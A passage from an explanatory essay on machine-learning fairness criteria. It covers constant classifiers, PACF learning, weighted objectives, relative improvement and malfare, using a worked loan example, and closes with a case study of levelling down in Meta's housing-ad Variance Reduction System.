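The extra accuracy may also benefit only one group. Suppose the bank approves everyone in group 0 and uses its ordinary classifier only in group 1. This rule makes 100 mistakes in group 0 and 160 in group 1, so its accuracy is 0.74. It meets the requirement even though it treats everyone in group 0 alike. Its D_opp is 0.10, lower than the ordinary classifier's 0.15.

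A constant classifier is sometimes correct. Hopkins and colleagues describe an example by Benedek and Itai in which the inputs are random points between 0 and 1. H contains always-1 and every classifier that outputs 1 on only a finite set of points, and one of these classifiers produces the labels. A learner can look at a single example and return always-1 if its label is 1 and always-0 otherwise. A random point almost never falls in a finite set, so this learner has zero error with probability 1. It would still fail a test that requires accuracy above τ, because τ is already 1.

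### Competing with the best fair classifier

A relative benchmark avoids this problem. Rothblum and Yona compare a learner with the most accurate fair predictor in H, in a definition they call probably approximately correct and fair (PACF) learning. With h(x) as the probability of predicting 1 and d as the metric, a predictor h is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if, for two people drawn at random,

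Pr( |h(x) − h(x')| > d(x, x') + γ ) ≤ α.

A PACF learner must work for every metric, every distribution and every choice of the tolerances. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a predictor that meets two conditions:

- it is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair in the population
- its error is at most ε above that of the best predictor in H that is (α′ − ε_α, γ′ − ε_γ)-approximately metric-fair.

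In the strong version, α′ = α and γ′ = γ, so the predictors in the benchmark are only slightly fairer than the learner's predictor has to be. The relaxed version allows smaller values of α′ and γ′, which leaves fewer predictors to compete with. Even then, the learner must do about as well as the best perfectly metric-fair predictor in H. Rothblum and Yona give polynomial-time learners that meet the relaxed version for linear and logistic predictors.

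Both conditions apply to the whole population, so a predictor that looks fair on the sample must also be fair to new people. Rothblum and Yona divide the sample into pairs, with each person in only one pair, and calculate the share of pairs that violate the condition. Because the pairs are independent, this share is close to the population's share for every predictor in H at once, if H is not too complex and the sample is large enough. The required sample size grows in proportion to 1/(ε_α² ε_γ²).

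A constant classifier always meets the first condition. It meets the second only if no sufficiently fair predictor in H is more accurate by more than ε. The same definition works for group fairness if we replace the metric condition with a limit on D. In Woodworth and colleagues' population of 1,000 applicants, a bank whose rules use only the feature X can satisfy equalized odds with a risk of 0.2. A learner that returns a constant has a risk of 0.5, so it fails the second condition.

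If the bank's rules use only the group A, the only fair classifiers in H are constants. The benchmark then has a risk of 0.5, so a constant classifier can again meet the requirement. The definition does not penalise the bank for choosing a poor H. If H contains no sufficiently fair classifier, there is no benchmark, and an improper learner can return a constant from outside H.

A constant classifier can also meet the relaxed version if the learner is compared only with exactly fair classifiers. In Van Rooyen's example, where a signal is noisy in only one group, only constant classifiers satisfy exact equalized odds, and their risk is 0.5. At a noise level of 10%, a tolerance of 0.10 allows a risk of 0.05. A learner that may use this tolerance can therefore still return a constant, with ten times the necessary risk.

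The tolerance α also leaves small groups unprotected. Suppose the metric puts everyone at distance 0, so only constants are perfectly fair. With α = 0.1, a classifier may refuse 5% of people and approve the rest, because two random people get different answers with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, which is below α. Everyone it refuses could belong to one minority. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their condition does not protect individuals or groups this small.

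### The weighted objective

The weighted objective R + λD also takes accuracy into account, but a large λ makes the constant win. A classifier with risk R and deviation D scores better than the best constant only if

λD < (1 − τ) − R.

The right side is the classifier's accuracy minus the constant's. This difference is 0.09 for the bank's ordinary classifier, which therefore does worse than always-1 when λ exceeds 0.3 under demographic parity, 0.36 under equalized odds, or 0.6 under equal opportunity.

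A classifier that makes no mistakes can still score worse on the objective than a constant one. On the loan table, the perfect classifier has a D_par of 0.25 and is 0.30 more accurate than lending to everyone, so under demographic parity, lending to everyone scores better when λ is above 1.2. Under equal opportunity, the perfect classifier has a deviation of 0 and scores better at every λ. In general, the constant classifier cannot be optimal if H contains an exactly fair classifier with accuracy above τ.

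At the other extreme, λ = 0 ignores fairness. Values in between trade accuracy against fairness. At λ = 0.3, for example, reducing a gap by 0.10 offsets three extra mistakes in every 100 decisions. Rothblum and Yona reject such trades because they treat fairness as a hard requirement, as a regulator might. They maximise accuracy only among predictors that meet it. This removes λ, but the tolerance has a similar effect, because a very strict tolerance may leave only constant predictors. A bank that uses the weighted objective can show whether its λ is too high by reporting the best constant classifier's score next to its own classifier's score.

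### Gain over a baseline in each group

A requirement can also apply to each group separately, which catches the rule that treats everyone in group 0 alike. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, start from a baseline predictor f_0, such as the more common label. Let G_g(f) be the gain of a predictor f in group g, meaning the baseline's risk in that group minus the risk of f there. The relative improvement of f is

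ρ_g(f) = G_g(f) / G_g(f_g*),

where f_g* is the predictor in H that is best for that group alone. The baseline scores 0 and the group's own best predictor scores 1. A predictor that is worse for the group than the baseline has a negative score. The learner chooses the predictor whose lowest score across the groups is as high as possible.

If the baseline is the constant with the lowest overall risk, a constant's lowest group score is never above 0, because a constant with a positive score in every group would have lower overall risk than the baseline.

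On the loan table, always-1 is wrong about 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1. Suppose the best classifiers in H for each group would reduce these error rates to 20% and 15%. The bank's ordinary classifier has error rates of 25% and 20%, so its scores are

- 0.25/0.30, or 83%, in group 0
- 0.05/0.10, or 50%, in group 1.

The rule that approves everyone in group 0 and uses the ordinary classifier in group 1 scores 0% in group 0 and 50% in group 1, so its lowest score is no better than that of always-1.

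Han and colleagues use ratios because some groups are easier to predict than others. In their example, a model predicts the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their ages. The possible improvement over the baseline is roughly ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret, an existing method, minimises the largest difference between any group's risk and the lowest risk that group could have. It achieves −74% of the possible improvement for white workers and 82% for non-white workers. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, the groups end up 1.74 and 1.8 units short of their best, which is nearly equal, but white workers would have been better off with the baseline. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gives both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

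This solution matches one the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed for bargaining problems in 1975. The groups are the bargainers, and the baseline is what they get if they fail to agree. If H contains the baseline, the learner can always return it, so no group has to end up worse off than under the baseline.

The score is undefined if no classifier in H improves on the baseline for some group, a case that Han and colleagues exclude by assumption. This happens with Pinzón and colleagues' 800 applicants, where every kind of applicant in group 1 will probably repay, so approving everyone is already best for that group. If H is poor, a high score may also reflect only a small improvement, because the score measures the share of the improvement achievable within H.

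A rule can score 100% on relative improvement in both groups while making the same decision for everyone within each group. The rule "approve group 1" does this in Woodworth and colleagues' population when the baseline is a fair coin, because no rule has a lower error rate in either group. Yet its D_odds is 1. Relative improvement measures how well a rule predicts in each group, so it cannot replace a comparison of approval rates or error types.

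### Scoring losses instead of gaps

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* leaves out gaps altogether. It combines the groups' risks into a single measure of harm called malfare,

M_p = (w_1 R_1^p + … + w_g R_g^p)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1,

where the weights w_i add up to 1. At p = 1, malfare is the weighted average of the groups' risks. As p grows, the groups with the highest risks count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off group matters. The paper derives this family from a short list of axioms. One of them says that, if the average risk stays the same, spreading the risk more evenly must not increase malfare.

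The table applies these measures to the loan example, with weights equal to the groups' shares of the population.

| | Always-1 | Constant in group 0 only | Bank's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Error rate in group 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Error rate in group 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lowest relative improvement | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Malfare, p = 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
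| Malfare, p = 2 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Malfare, worst group only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The bank's classifier has lower risk than always-1 in both groups, so it has lower malfare for every p. Unlike raising λ, giving more weight to fairness by raising p therefore doesn't make always-1 preferable to the bank's classifier.

A fair-PAC learner must come within ε of the lowest malfare in H, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every p and any groups and weights. For classifiers with two possible predictions, the paper shows that such a learner exists exactly when H is PAC learnable. The proof is short when some classifier in H makes no mistakes in any group. The learner draws equally from all g groups and trains an ordinary PAC learner to an error of ε/g on the combined data. Each group is 1/g of that data, so no group's error can exceed ε.

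A constant classifier can sometimes meet this requirement too. If H contains only constants, one of them is the best available. If nothing predicts repayment in group 0 and half the group would repay, every classifier is wrong about half of that group. When only the worst group's result counts, always-1 therefore ties with a classifier that is right about everyone in group 1. At p = 2, the second classifier has lower malfare, 0.22 against 0.32.

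In an experiment on the Adult dataset, where the task is predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, the paper varied p for five racial groups. At p = 1 the model did badly for small groups, as expected when 85% of the people are white. Raising p mostly helped the Black group (about 10% of the data) at first, and then the Native American group (about 1%). But the model also overfitted the smallest groups, some of which had only about 400 people.

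Malfare doesn't detect every kind of unfairness. "Approve group 1" has an error rate of 0.1 in both groups, so its malfare is 0.1 at every p, although it refuses everyone in group 0 who would repay. The paper opposes parity constraints on the grounds that they can harm the disadvantaged groups they are supposed to help, and cites two earlier studies in support.

### Levelling down in Meta's advertising system

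Levelling down equalises groups by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone else. A settlement between Meta and the US government shows how a parity target can allow this.

The government had accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing adverts. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, the June 2022 settlement required Meta to pay a penalty of $115,054 and build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce racial and other disparities. The Justice Department later announced that the two sides had agreed on compliance targets, with court oversight through June 27, 2026.

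The targets compare each group's share of an advert's impressions (the occasions on which someone sees it) with the group's share of all the adverts that the advert's eligible audience saw in the past 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares across the groups. If men and women should each get 50% of the impressions but get 60% and 40%, the variance is 10%. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of adverts when measured by gender and for 81% when measured by race.

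The variance depends only on each group's share of impressions. Suppose 600 impressions go to men and 400 to women, and Meta removes 200 of the men's impressions. The variance falls from 0.10 to 0, but no additional women see the advert. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the targets allow this because they do not require the system to maintain the total number of impressions.

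Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that an independent reviewer found the system met the agreed standards. To find out what else it did, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought adverts as ordinary customers. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as a housing advert, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. The six adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each was tested for two attributes (race and gender) with three audiences per attribute, which made 36 pairs. Every advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, and the audiences came from North Carolina voter records, balanced by race and gender.

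VRS reduced variance. By race, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. However, VRS reduced the average number of people who saw an advert by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. For the hair product, which Meta would otherwise show disproportionately to Black users and women, both groups lost exposure in four of the six pairs.

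The evidence for levelling down in particular is thin because it comes from six pairs with one advert that was not for housing. The two versions of each advert also went to separate audiences, where competition from other advertisers may have differed. Imana and colleagues had to estimate the target shares from the adverts that ran with VRS, and this favours VRS when they measure variance. The fall in the number of people reached does not depend on that estimate.

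As a simple alternative to one $20 campaign with VRS, they also ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of the 36 comparisons, each group got more exposure than under VRS, and the cost per person was lower. Splitting the budget doesn't guarantee equal impressions, but the result shows that the settlement's goals didn't require the loss of exposure.

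Imana and colleagues recommend that future regulation address levelling down explicitly. They suggest, as one option, requiring that VRS never reduce an advert's impressions below the number it would get without the system. They also want regulators to count people instead of impressions. Under the current metric, showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal.

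### Fixing the total number of impressions

The proposal for a minimum number of impressions draws on simulations in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024). The simulated platform decides whether to show a job or housing advert to each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. In one scenario, men and women are equally likely to click, and the platform earns 0.2 per click. Showing a man something else is worth 0.03 to the platform. Showing a woman something else is worth more, because other advertisers compete for women's attention.

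Without a fairness rule, the platform shows the advert to anyone whose expected click revenue exceeds the value of the alternative. For men, this requires a click probability above 0.15, which about 90 of the 1,000 men have. Once the alternative for women is worth more than 0.2, it exceeds the revenue from even a certain click, so the platform shows the advert to no women.

Now suppose the platform must treat the groups equally. Showing the advert to one man and one woman earns at most 0.4. When the alternative for women is worth 0.353, the platform gives up alternatives worth 0.383 in total for each such pair, so the advert is worth showing to almost nobody. Baumann and colleagues found that from about this value on, the platform's best fair policy was to show the advert to nobody, which costs the men their 90 impressions without giving the women any.

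Baumann and colleagues then required the total number of impressions to stay at its original level. In this example, the platform would have to show the advert to about 45 men and 45 women. Men still lose, but women now gain, and the platform bears the cost. They warn that a real platform could pass this cost on to advertisers unless regulation prevents it. Their model also leaves out the details of the auction.

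### How levelling down differs from a constant classifier

Levelling down and constant classifiers can both satisfy a parity criterion without doing anything for the disadvantaged group. However, levelling down is a change from one outcome to another rather than a property of a single classifier. In the simulations, the two coincide only when the platform shows the advert to nobody and so applies always-0.

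An advert with no impressions would not count towards Meta's targets, because it has no shares of impressions to compare and the targets cover only adverts with at least 300 impressions. The adverts in the experiment still reached many people, and the system still chose who saw them.

A constant classifier can also level up. If the bank replaces its ordinary classifier with always-1, the approval rate rises from 50% to 100% in group 0 and from 80% to 100% in group 1.

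A levelled-down classifier can be quite accurate. Suppose the bank leaves group 0 alone and cuts group 1's approval rate from 80% to 50%. Using better information, it withdraws 240 approvals, including those of all 100 defaulters it had approved. The other 140 people would have repaid. D_par is now 0 and accuracy is 0.75, so the rule passes the test of trivial accuracy. Relative improvement exposes the problem, because group 1's error rate is now 25%, the same as under always-1, which gives that group a score of 0.

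Fixing the total number of approvals does not exclude every constant classifier. The bank's ordinary classifier approves 740 of the 1,000 applicants. A lottery that approves each applicant with probability 0.74 approves the same number on average and is perfectly fair, but its risk is 0.404. That makes it a bad rule for a lender, though a lottery may be reasonable for showing a housing advert, because people benefit from seeing the advert even if the platform can't predict who will click.

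### The case for keeping parity measures

Parity measures are still useful despite these defects because they need only counts and so are easy to check. The reviewer in the Meta case, the consultancy Guidehouse, recalculated each advert's variance from aggregate tables. To check relative improvement or PACF learning, a reviewer would also need labels and an estimate of the lowest risk that any suitable classifier in H could achieve. Checking parity still depends on the company reporting its counts honestly, and Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse could not independently verify Meta's counts and received no information about costs.

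Parity measures also detect unfairness that accuracy-based scores miss, as D_odds does for "approve group 1".

Researchers generally intend fairness criteria to be used alongside an accuracy requirement, as Hardt and colleagues and Rothblum and Yona do. Meta's compliance targets were not paired with any such requirement. They could have been paired with a minimum number of people reached, which a reviewer could check with one more column of counts.
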